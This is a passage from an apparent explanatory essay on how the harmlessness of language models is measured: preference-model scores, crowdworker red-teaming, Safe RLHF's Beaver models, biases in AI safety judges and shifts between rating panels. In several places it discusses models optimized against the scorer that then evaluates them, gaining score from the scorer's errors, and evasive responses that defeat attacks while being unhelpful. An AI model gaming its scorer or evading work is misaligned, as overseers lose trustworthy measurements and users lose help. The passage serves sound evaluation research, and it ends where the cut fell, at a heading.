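Human votes are a stronger check. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues compared Elo scores from workers' votes with those predicted by their preference model, using snapshots of a language model at different stages of RLHF. To get the predictions, they averaged the preference model's scores for each snapshot's responses to held-out prompts and converted the averages to Elo points. The predicted Elo scores were much higher than those from workers' votes.

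The researchers then scored the responses from the conversations in which workers had voted. This removed a significant part of the discrepancy, which suggests that the type of conversation contributed to it. In the workers' tests, the two competing models wrote every response, whereas on the held-out prompts each snapshot added only one response to a conversation that other models had written.

Next, they used the preference model to pick a winner in each of the workers' comparisons and fitted new Elo scores to those picks. This made little difference, so averaging scores before converting them, which can exaggerate a lead, evidently wasn't the main problem. The remaining discrepancy came from cases where the preference model and the workers picked different responses.

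Bai and colleagues made this comparison for helpfulness only. The result could be worse for harmlessness, since that was where they had found over-optimization.

### The 2022 red-teaming study

Later in 2022, Anthropic published a study that measured harmlessness with both human ratings and a preference model. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers. They tested models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and made four types of model at each size:

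- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- The rejection-sampling model generated 16 responses with the prompted model and showed the attacker the two that a preference model scored as least harmful.
- The RLHF model started as the prompted model and then trained to raise a preference model's score.

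The researchers assigned each worker a model at random and didn't tell them which one. Each worker described a planned attack and then held a conversation, usually of one to four turns, choosing the more harmful of two responses at each turn. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Anthropic later used ratings of this kind to train the model that produces the absolute harmfulness score in *Constitutional AI*.

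The researchers used the preference model for two more measures. It scored every response in the conversation, and they kept the lowest score to measure the worst response. They report that using the average instead made no significant difference. They also ran the model on the worker's description of the attack to estimate how harmful the worker's intention was.

The two measures of the outcome agree about some models but not about the effect of size.

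| | Attackers' ratings | Lowest preference-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and prompted models | No discernible difference | Little difference |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Among the least harmful |
| RLHF as models get larger | No clear trend | Less harmful |

The paper's abstract says that RLHF models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale", without naming a measure. The preference-model score supports this claim, but the attackers' ratings don't.

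Sampling error probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Workers attacked the smallest RLHF model 2,498 times and the largest 3,081 times. If the attacks were independent, the standard error of the difference between their average ratings would be at most about 0.05 points on the 0-to-4 scale. About 50 workers made 80 per cent of the study's attacks, so the real error is larger, but a strong trend should still have been visible.

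### Training and testing with the same scorer

The preference-model score also has a circularity problem. Ganguli and colleagues trained the RLHF models to score well on the same kind of preference model that they later used to evaluate them. They acknowledge in a footnote that these models were "explicitly trained" to maximize harmlessness, so good scores were expected. Rejection sampling has the same problem, because they used the preference model to select the responses that it later scored. As in the invented example, part of the gain in score could come from the preference model's errors.

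Circularity could even contribute to the trend with size. The researchers trained each RLHF model against a preference model of the same size. If the largest preference model scored all the conversations, the 52-billion-parameter RLHF model had trained against the scorer itself, while the others had trained against smaller, weaker preference models. In the April paper, language models trained against small preference models eventually did poorly when the largest one scored them.

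A less troubling explanation is that larger preference models, because they are more robust, may have taught the larger RLHF models to be less harmful in ways that people would also recognize. Attackers' ratings might not reflect a real improvement, because an attacker can call an attack "very successful" whether the response is rude or dangerous. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to score the stored conversations with a preference model from another laboratory, and to have people who hadn't made the attacks rate a sample of conversations from each model size.

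The result for rejection sampling is much better supported. Attackers, who never saw the preference model's scores and didn't know which model they faced, also had the least success against rejection sampling. The size of its advantage remains uncertain. At 52 billion parameters, rejection sampling and RLHF have the same preference-model score, but this may be partly because both methods optimized that score.

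The attackers' ratings also don't show that people would like the rejection-sampling model's responses. Ganguli and colleagues thought the model tended to be harmless by being evasive. An evasive response defeats an attack, so it does well on attackers' ratings, but Anthropic's December workers might have penalized the evasiveness.

The comparison between the plain and prompted models avoids the circularity, because the researchers hadn't optimized either model against the preference model. On both measures, the prompt's 14 example conversations helped little. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had reduced toxic responses in their earlier tests on fixed prompts. They suggest the fixed prompts were less adversarial than live attacks.

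### How far people agreed about success

The attackers' ratings have their own weakness, which is that people often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance:

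κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. On the five-point scale, kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. This understates their agreement, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and everything else as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. It reached 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

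Across the whole study, attackers reported success about 35 per cent of the time. If the raters in this sample judged attacks successful at the same rate, two of them would agree by chance on 54.5 per cent of conversations. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agreed on about 77 per cent and gave opposite verdicts on nearly a quarter.

Random disagreements largely cancel out in an average over thousands of attacks, so a comparison between two models can still be sound. The success rate itself is less reliable, because another study with stricter or more lenient raters could report 25 or 45 per cent for the same conversations.

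Differences between workers could also distort the comparison, because some were much better than others at provoking harmful responses and a few made a large share of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline and adjusted for the harmfulness of the planned attack and the platform that supplied the worker. Their main results still held after these adjustments.

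These controls make it unlikely that a few prolific or skilled attackers produced the results. They can't remove the circularity, because they adjust for who made the attack while the same preference model still does the scoring. The adjustment for intention also relies on the preference model, which was trained on chatbot responses but is applied here to workers' descriptions.

When the researchers compared the outcome measures directly, more successful attacks tended to have lower harmlessness scores, but scores varied widely among attacks with the same success rating. The preference model is therefore a poor substitute for a person's judgment of a single conversation. It may still be useful for comparing models' average scores, if its errors don't favor one of the models.

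### Newer preference models disagree about safety

Preference models have improved since 2022, but replacing one with another can still reverse a judgment about safety. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) examines how people and preference models rate different ways of answering sensitive requests. On harmful requests from the CASE-Bench test set, QRM-Gemma and a preference model from the Tulu family scored full compliance highest whatever the user's motive, while other preference models ranked it lower. A study using QRM-Gemma could therefore rate a fully compliant language model above a cautious one, and a study using one of the others could rate them in the opposite order.

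The preference models also differed from users. Users liked partial compliance best, but preference models often gave it the lowest score. Several gave their highest score to a direct refusal when the user had a malicious motive, although users rated direct refusals much lower. The models' scores therefore can't substitute for users' votes, but the models weren't necessarily wrong about harm, because a user may like an answer that should have been a refusal.

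QRM-Gemma-2-27B, apparently the same preference model, gets 95.8 per cent on the safety part of RewardBench 2. The test's design may explain the high score. Each of the 450 safety items has one response that refuses the request and three that comply, and the preference model must score the refusal highest. In one example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun and the correct response is a refusal. Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request on which people disagree about the right behavior, and checked every item by hand. A high score therefore shows that a preference model scores refusal above compliance in fairly clear cases. It doesn't show how the model would rank an explained refusal against an evasive one, and a model that always scored refusals highest would get every item right.

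Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests preference models on altered inputs, found widespread weaknesses in their safety judgments. For some models, the measured risk was several times higher on RewardBench 2's safety items than on RM-Bench's. A laboratory that validated its scorer only on RM-Bench could easily overestimate the scorer's reliability.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how preference models rank a wide range of things that people had rated on a voting website. The average Kendall's tau between two preference models was 0.55, which means that, if there are no ties, they put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. The models agreed much less with people, especially about the things that people rated lowest. These things weren't responses to harmful requests, so the figure can't be applied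 directly to harmlessness scores, but it is a good reason not to treat preference models as interchangeable.

*Artificial Hivemind* reports that preference-model scores match human ratings less well when responses are of similar quality or when people disagree about them. Both conditions are likely when researchers compare two well-trained assistants, since both assistants will refuse most obviously harmful requests.

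A preference model may also favor responses from its own model family, since developers usually build one from an existing language model. To test this, Malik and colleagues collected eight language models' responses to 977 ordinary chat prompts and ranked them with three groups of preference models, built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Each group ranked responses from its own family slightly higher than the other groups did. A company that uses its own preference model to compare its assistant with a competitor's may therefore give its assistant a small advantage, even if it never trained the assistant on that model's scores.

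### What benchmark scores predict

Researchers often choose a preference model by its benchmark score, which makes sense only if the score predicts how well the model works in use. By 2024, the original RewardBench no longer predicted this well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best preference models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

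Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt with a single language model and used each of 113 preference models to pick the best. Preference models with higher scores on RewardBench 2 generally picked better responses, with a correlation of 0.87. The tests covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, but not safety. Because the responses all came from one language model, the result also doesn't show that these preference models can rank different language models by harmlessness.

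The benchmark was much less informative about RLHF. The researchers trained the same language model with 17 preference models and averaged its results on nine tasks. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1.

| Preference model | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's average after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, both preference datasets | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, one dataset, trained for longer | 49.8 | 60.2 |
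| Built on a Tulu model, prompts unlike those used in RLHF | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| Built on a Llama model, both preference datasets | 72.9 | 54.5 |

The first two preference models are 18 points apart on the benchmark but produced almost equally good language models. The highest-scoring one barely improved the language model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the language model being trained, which was a Tulu model, and the preference model, which came from a Llama model. The Tulu and Llama models had started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their later training.

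An average benchmark score can also hide changes in a preference model's accuracy on safety. When the researchers built preference models from later stages of Tulu's training, the average rose slightly, from 68.2 to 68.7, while safety accuracy fell from 89.8 to about 86 per cent. A harmlessness study should therefore report its preference model's exact version and, separately from the average, its safety accuracy.

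More recent evidence doesn't settle how well benchmarks predict results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether preference models can account for individual users' tastes, compares how the models rank on benchmarks with how they rank in use. For its own benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.26 when preference models picked among responses and 0.37 after reinforcement learning. For two older personalization benchmarks, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. These values are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had ranked only six preference models. With six models, none of the correlations would be distinguishable from zero.

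Perfectly predicting people's preferences wouldn't make a preference model a reliable measure of safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares language models' answers to clinical questions using pairwise preferences and a separate safety rubric. Some of the most preferred models had substantial rates of safety failure, while some with much better safety results ranked considerably lower. A preference model that reproduced those preferences exactly would give the same misleading ranking. Asking people specifically which answer is less harmful might reduce the problem, but only if they can recognize dangerous clinical errors.

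## Safe RLHF, with separate questions and a GPT-4 judge

For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University asked workers two separate questions about each pair of responses: which is more helpful, and which is less harmful. They used the answers to train three successive models called Beaver, and scored the models with votes from both people and OpenAI's GPT-4. In the human votes, the last Beaver model scored 238 Elo points higher than its starting model on harmlessness. Anthropic's constitutional model led its HH model by about 120 points in December 2022, but the two studies measured different things, so the larger gap doesn't mean that the Peking University method works better.

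### Asking about help and harm separately

Workers who are asked only which response is better overall must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully and clearly, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Two workers can agree about which response is more helpful and which is less harmful, and still disagree about which is better overall.

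In the Safe RLHF study, workers first labeled each response as safe or unsafe. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include violence, self-harm and privacy violations, but also lying, cheating and "controversial topics, politics". Workers then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

To test whether this separation helped, the researchers also collected a single overall preference for responses from the first round. Workers agreed with one another on 61.65 per cent of these judgments, compared with 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety. Assuming chance agreement of 50 per cent, kappa was 0.23 for the overall preference, 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. Separate questions produced more consistent answers, although workers still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgments.

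Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, since workers would also agree if they all picked the shorter response. The researchers' own checks provide some further support, as they approved at least 90 per cent of the separate judgments they inspected but less than 80 per cent of the combined ones.

The approval rate can't measure the same thing as the agreement between workers. If two workers each match the researchers on 90 per cent of items, then both match the researchers on at least 80 per cent, and so agree with each other at least that often. The actual rates of agreement between workers were below 70 per cent. The researchers may have been lenient about close calls or inspected different data, so the 90 per cent approval rate isn't comparable with the 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers.

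The Safe RLHF study kept only 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, and those 70 had all matched the researchers' answer key at least 90 per cent of the time. Its harmlessness labels therefore reflect the research team's definition of "harmless", whereas Anthropic had largely let workers use their own intuitions.

The researchers also trained a model on the combined preferences. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison is weaker evidence for asking separate questions, because the training method also changed.

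### What the Beaver scores measure

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model with some training in following instructions. In each of three rounds, they used workers' rankings to train two preference models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives more harmful responses higher scores. They then trained the language model to raise its average reward, with a penalty for harm that grew whenever the average cost exceeded a limit.

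The cost model avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero because it also learned from the safety labels. For a response with cost C, its training penalty includes

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−s × C)))

where s is +1 if workers labeled the response unsafe and −1 if they labeled it safe. Training pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. A single positive score therefore means that the model predicts the response is unsafe. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds made this prediction correctly for about 86 per cent of test responses.

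The Elo scores have no such boundary between safe and unsafe. The researchers set Alpaca-7B at 1000, and the table shows how many points higher Beaver-v3, the last model, scored, with the corresponding win rates in brackets.

| Beaver-v3's gain over Alpaca-7B | GPT-4's votes | People's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +244.91 (80%) | +363.86 (89%) |
| Harmlessness | +268.31 (82%) | +237.98 (80%) |

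Dai and colleagues call the two sets of evaluations "almost consistent". That is fair for harmlessness, where the gains differ by 30 points, or less than three percentage points of win rate. For helpfulness, the gain was 119 points larger in people's votes than in GPT-4's.

The paper doesn't report how many comparisons produced these scores, so a reader can't calculate their standard errors. If each type of judge made 400 independent comparisons between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3, the standard error of the difference between the two harmlessness gains would be about 31 points, and the 30-point difference could easily be chance. The 119-point difference would be more than three standard errors, but with only 100 comparisons it could be chance too.

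Workers also labeled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. If workers always preferred a safe response to a harmful one and split all other pairs evenly, these rates would give Beaver-v3 a 75 per cent win rate and a lead of 194 points. Most of the 238-point gain could therefore come from the fall in harmful responses.

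GPT-4's harmlessness score partly measures helpfulness, because its instructions didn't separate the two as cleanly as the workers' questions did. The harmlessness prompt lists the 14 categories, but under it the higher score should go to the response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information". A response that already meets the safety criteria also "has to try to bring more helpful information". A refusal that includes a crisis line should therefore score above a bare refusal, even if both are equally harmless.

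### Why a Beaver gain and an Anthropic gain don't compare

The reference models were very different. Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses to more than half of the evaluation prompts, so even a model that refused everything would have beaten it by a large margin. Anthropic's HH model had already been trained on harmlessness preferences, which left the constitutional model less room to improve on it.

The prompts differed too. Beaver and Alpaca-7B answered the same written prompts, one response each, whereas Anthropic's workers held live conversations.

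The definitions of harm overlap only partly. An even-handed explanation of a political dispute might count as unsafe under the Safe RLHF category for controversial topics, while an Anthropic worker might see nothing wrong with it. In December 2022, Anthropic's workers also penalized evasive responses when comparisons were close. Workers in the Safe RLHF study could mark such responses down for helpfulness instead.

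Finally, Safe RLHF's judges were either 70 workers who had passed the researchers' test or GPT-4 with separate instructions, while Anthropic's were crowdworkers from Surge AI. Any of these four differences could change a gain by an unknown amount, and the studies share no model that would help a reader estimate the total effect.

### How the mix of prompts changes a score

Changing the prompts can greatly change the score, even when the models and judges stay the same. In an invented example, model X beats model Y on 80 per cent of overtly harmful prompts, such as a request for help with a burglary. It wins on only 40 per cent of subtle ones, such as an innocent-sounding question whose answer would help a stalker.

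| Share of prompts that are overtly harmful | X's win rate | X's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +241 |
| 75% | 70% | +147 |
| 50% | 60% | +70 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 40% | −70 |

One laboratory could use the 75/25 mix and report a clear lead for X, while another used the 25/75 mix and reported a tie. Both would be right about their own prompts, and more votes would only make them more confident in their different answers. The laboratories could avoid this by reporting a win rate for each type of prompt. Readers could then weight the rates by the requests they expect before converting the result to Elo points.

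Dai and colleagues built their evaluation set from prompts they designed for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming sessions. They don't give the size of each part, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the scores.

The red-teaming prompts probably favor Beaver-v3 over the earlier Beavers. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The evaluation set therefore includes prompts chosen because Beaver-v1 or Beaver-v2 had trouble with them. Beaver-v3 could also learn from other prompts written in the same sessions. The effect on its lead over Alpaca-7B is less clear, because the researchers did no red-teaming before the first round.

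### Fixed prompts and live conversations

A fixed set of prompts gives every model the same repeatable test, but it can miss harm that a person would find by trying again. Suppose model M has a 5 per cent chance of giving a harmful response at each attempt, however the person words the request. Model N gives harmful responses to 8 per cent of requests and refuses the rest under any wording. With one attempt per request, M looks safer. But over four attempts, M gives at least one harmful response to about 19 per cent of requests, while N stays at 8 per cent.

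Live conversations are better for showing what a determined person can get from a model, but their scores also depend on who writes the prompts. Fixed prompts are better for comparing two models, provided the developers haven't trained either one on the test.

The red-teaming prompts in the Safe RLHF evaluation fall between the two approaches. Researchers adapted them to Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, then used them unchanged on Beaver-v3. Beaver-v3's 2.45 per cent rate of harmful responses is therefore little evidence of how it would fare against someone who had studied Beaver-v3's weaknesses.

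### What can move an AI judge's verdict

GPT-4 and human judges gave Beaver-v3 similar harmlessness scores, but agreement about one gain doesn't show that a language model will judge safety reliably in other studies. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 AI judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harm. Three people judged each pair, and the AI judges agreed with the majority in 62 to 71 per cent of cases.

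The researchers then changed one model's responses in ways that shouldn't affect their safety, or swapped the order of the two responses, and measured the change in win rate.

| Change | Largest shift in win rate |
|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 29 points |
| Adding an apology at the start | 15 points |
| Citing a fake authority | 8 points |
| Rewording at greater length | 2 points |

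From a 50% win rate, a 15-point shift equals about 108 Elo points, nearly as much as the constitutional model's lead over the HH model. A 29-point shift equals about 230, close to Beaver-v3's whole gain in human ratings. Length mattered much less than researchers usually expect with AI judges. It may matter more outside safety, because Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that irrelevant padding affected even their stronger judges on a general test.

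Researchers can largely cancel the effect of order by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Newer judges still need this correction. Yang and colleagues found that one of their more accurate judges changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when they reversed the order. Bias toward apologies is harder to remove because some models apologize more than others. The sentence that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added also contained a refusal, and four of the five Beaver-v3 refusals printed in the Safe RLHF paper begin with "I cannot". GPT-4 might have favored Beaver-v3 partly for this phrasing, but human raters gave a similar score, which suggests that any such effect was small.

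An added refusal can also mislead a judge that sees only one response at a time. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. When the researchers added a refusal sentence to the harmful replies and left the rest unchanged, GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9 per cent of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.4 per cent. Chance variation doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.5 per cent of the original replies when the researchers repeated the test.

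A shorter prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to grade only the harmful content cut its error rate from 19.9 to 1.7 per cent. The original prompt had already warned that a reply could refuse and then give harmful details, so warning a judge about a bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Safe RLHF also told GPT-4 to ignore the order and length of responses, but that instruction alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 ignored them.

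Much smaller changes in wording can change the scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and used each to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's estimated rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, depending on the prompt. It had the highest rate under every prompt, but the order of models with closer rates changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than GLM-5 under one prompt (5.8 against 7.9 per cent) and a higher rate under another (16.8 against 15.0).

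Copyright requests, a quarter of the set, caused most of this instability. The judge's rate for them varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt was most accurate.

Changing the definition of harm given to a judge may have too little effect on its scores. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests whether judges follow a safety policy that differs from their own standards, such as one that makes alcohol an unsafe topic, and reports that they mostly keep to their own standards. Two studies could therefore give the same judge different definitions of harm and get scores that reflect neither.

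A judge's accuracy also depends on the style and subject of the response. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety classifiers on 50 harmful and 50 safe responses. The classifiers missed between 2 and 50 per cent of the harmful ones. When the researchers had another model rewrite the responses as stories, the share that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12 to 36 per cent, although human annotators still gave the same labels. With only 50 harmful responses, these rates are rough. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) adds that judges recognize explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, so a judge that does well on average can still do poorly on a particular study's subject.

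Updating the judge to a newer version can also change the results. In a test outside safety, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a switch from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 with the same prompts and score threshold. The new version gave the same score to 93 per cent of the proposals it judged, and 59 per cent of the top-rated group changed. But Yang and colleagues found that accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive releases of the MiniMax model. If a study reports only that it used "GPT-4", readers can't tell whether a difference between its judge version and another study's has a large or small effect.

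### The case for AI judges

Human raters have many of the same weaknesses as AI judges, and their errors are harder to study. Anthropic couldn't cheaply send the same conversations back to the same workers with 12 different instructions, but Zhang did the equivalent with an AI judge and isolated the effect of the wording. Zhou and colleagues tested eight judges on several thousand versions of their replies for less than $10. A laboratory that stores its responses can run such checks before publishing, and others can rescore the responses if they later doubt the judge.

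AI judges can also be very consistent. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their test with the same settings, Mixtral 8x7B's verdicts were identical. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts changed in 5.7 per cent of cases, but the changes mostly canceled out, and the win rates of the models being tested moved by only half a point. When a judge is this consistent, a change in scores under the same protocol probably comes from the models being tested. The judge can still be inaccurate, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

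Taking several votes from one judge helps little for the same reason. In tests by Yang and colleagues, going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. A panel of different judges can help more. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges, two of which had opposite order biases, and found the panel much less sensitive to order and apologies than most single judges, though both still had some effect.

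Researchers can freeze a judge only if they control a copy of it, as they can with a model whose weights are downloadable. In the essay-scoring study *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), one of the 12 judges has no English scores because its provider withdrew it between the Portuguese and English parts of the experiment.

An audit also requires the judge's full answers, because the software that extracts a verdict from each one can fail. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment in which pairs of judges debated before deciding, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their software had counted first-round answers it couldn't read as votes for response A, and they hadn't saved the original text, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

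## Different people judging or attacking the same models

A laboratory can't keep a panel of people unchanged the way it can a stored AI judge. Workers leave, new ones join, and those who stay get better at the task. In red-teaming, these changes can affect both the prompts and the verdicts, because the people who attack a model often judge its responses too.

### Attackers who improve with practice

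Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) ran into this problem in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* while collecting Bot-Adversarial Dialogues, the dataset Anthropic later used to check its preference model. They asked crowdworkers to talk naturally with a chatbot while trying to get it to say something unsafe. Each conversation had 14 turns, starting with the worker, so the bot gave seven responses. The worker marked each response as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed how much of the population would agree, from almost nobody to more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

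The 5,784 conversations involved ten bots. Workers got unsafe responses from the basic BlenderBot model 29.4 per cent of the time. When a safety classifier screened its messages, the rate fell to 9.9 per cent. A version trained to use gender-neutral language gave unsafe responses 40.1 per cent of the time, which makes it look worse than the basic model.

Xu and colleagues caution against using these rates to evaluate the bots, because the workers' experience and skill varied over the months of collection. In their data, the bots replied offensively about a third of the time when a worker's message was offensive, and 12.9 per cent of the time when it was not. If new workers sent offensive messages 40 per cent of the time, and experienced workers, having learned what works, did so 80 per cent of the time, a bot with those two reply rates would reply offensively 21 per cent of the time to the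 new workers and 29 per cent to the experienced ones. The same bot would therefore appear eight points worse if it happened to be tested late, by experienced workers.

For the actual evaluation, the researchers cut short 180 of the conversations and had every model reply to the same fragments. Here the gender-neutral model did about as well as the basic one, with around 55 per cent of replies judged acceptable.

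| Model | Unsafe in live attacks | Unacceptable on fixed fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Basic BlenderBot | 29.4% | 45% |
| Gender-neutral version | 40.1% | about 45% |
| With safety classifier | 9.9% | 12.8% |

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the 11-point difference in live attacks. Each of the two bots gave nearly 6,000 responses, and even if all seven responses in a conversation always got the same label, the standard error of the difference would be only about 2.3 points. The fixed test, with one reply per fragment, would have a standard error of about five points, so it could have missed a modest real difference. In the live conversations, a bot's early replies also affected what the worker wrote next, so the workers' skill may not explain the whole discrepancy between the two methods. The classifier's advantage is much safer to rely on because it is large under both.

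Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study assigned workers to bots at random throughout data collection, which should have spread experienced attackers evenly across the bots. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within a study, but not between studies whose attackers differ in skill.

### When workers decide what harm means

Anthropic's April 2022 workers had no definition of harm, and they interpreted the task very differently from one another. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting public dataset, using a clustering algorithm to sort the red-teaming prompts into ten groups by similarity of wording and meaning. Nine groups were recognizable kinds of harm: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence and drugs. The researchers labeled the tenth group, which included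 a question about the noises dinosaurs made, "irrelevant". They also mention a worker who asked whether time flows only forward.

The boundary of the tenth group is imprecise because the algorithm has to assign every prompt to a group. One example listed as irrelevant is a pun on a Hispanic accent, which many people would call offensive. Still, some workers clearly asked harmless questions in a task meant to provoke harm.

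Irrelevant prompts dilute a harmlessness score. In a hypothetical example, judges prefer model A's responses on 80 per cent of harmful prompts, a lead of 241 Elo points. If a fifth of the prompts are irrelevant and judges split evenly on those, A's overall win rate falls to 74 per cent and its lead falls to 182 points.

Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 of the responses that workers had chosen as the less harmful of a pair. They classed 43.7 per cent as harmful, 44.5 per cent as unhelpful and only 11.8 per cent as acceptable. Most of the unhelpful responses came from a lack of ability, with the model repeating the question, misunderstanding it or producing nonsense. Workers reasonably preferred nonsense to abuse, so a model could be judged less harmful even when it was too weak to follow the request.

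The 11.8 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic, because a response counted as acceptable only if the model declined to engage or explained why the subject was harmful. An ordinary, correct answer to the question about time doesn't clearly fit either criterion. The share of harmful responses is more informative, and confirms that workers often had to choose between two bad responses. A clearer definition of harm wouldn't have prevented that. In BeaverTails, a related dataset from the Safe RLHF researchers, annotators checked responses against 14 categories of harm, and 45 per cent of the preferred responses were still harmful.

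The auditors also disagreed with one another. Two of them labeled the same 400 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, which means they agreed on roughly 70 per cent of responses. Their totals were still close. One counted 184 unhelpful, 162 harmful and 54 acceptable responses, and the other counted 183, 170 and 60. The second auditor's totals add up to 413, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. If the totals are roughly right, the dataset's overall composition is much better established than the label on any one response.

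### Repeating a test with a new panel

Van Doren and Ford (2025), researchers at the data company Appen, came closer to a controlled comparison over time in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. They tested four models that accept both text and images. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. Half combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only versions of the same attacks. Seventeen annotators rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written them.

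Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same prompts to newer models from the same four companies. This time 12 annotators rated the 2,904 responses. Each apparently rated every response, since there were 34,848 ratings, exactly 12 times 2,904. An analysis covering both phases lists 29 participants, the sum of the first panel's 17 and the second's 12, so the two panels probably had nobody in common.

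The prompts stayed the same, so they didn't cause any change in the scores. But the models and the people changed at the same time, and comparing raw averages can't separate their effects. For example, stricter annotators would make every new model look more harmful.

Ford and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a statistical model that gave each annotator a personal baseline for severity. An annotator one standard deviation harsher than average had about 1.8 times the odds of giving a response a higher rating. Averaging over 17 and 12 people reduces the effect, but the odds for two panels drawn from the same population could still easily differ by a factor of up to about 1.6 in either direction. Because the panel changed between phases, the published standard error for comparing two models rises from about 0.06 on the statistical model's log-odds scale when both are from the same phase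 to about 0.24 when they are from different phases.

The researchers' estimates give the following changes in the odds of a higher harm rating, where 1 means no change.

| Old and new model | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 0.5 | 1.0 |

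The text-only changes for Claude, Pixtral and Qwen are small enough that a difference between panels could explain them. The changes on prompts with images are larger, and a uniformly harsher panel can't explain why the GPT models look worse while the Pixtral models look better. Regardless of how severe each panel was, GPT and Claude became more harmful relative to Pixtral and Qwen on these prompts.

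That conclusion assumes that harsh annotators are equally harsh about everything. If the second panel was especially strict about the kind of response GPT-5 tends to give, a personal baseline wouldn't correct for it. Ford and colleagues also report that the fitting procedure stopped before fully converging on its best estimates, so the exact figures are provisional. The researchers could have checked both problems by having the second panel rate some stored responses from the first phase. Rating 300 of these responses would have added 3,600 ratings, about a tenth of the second phase's work.

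### A result that depends on the threshold

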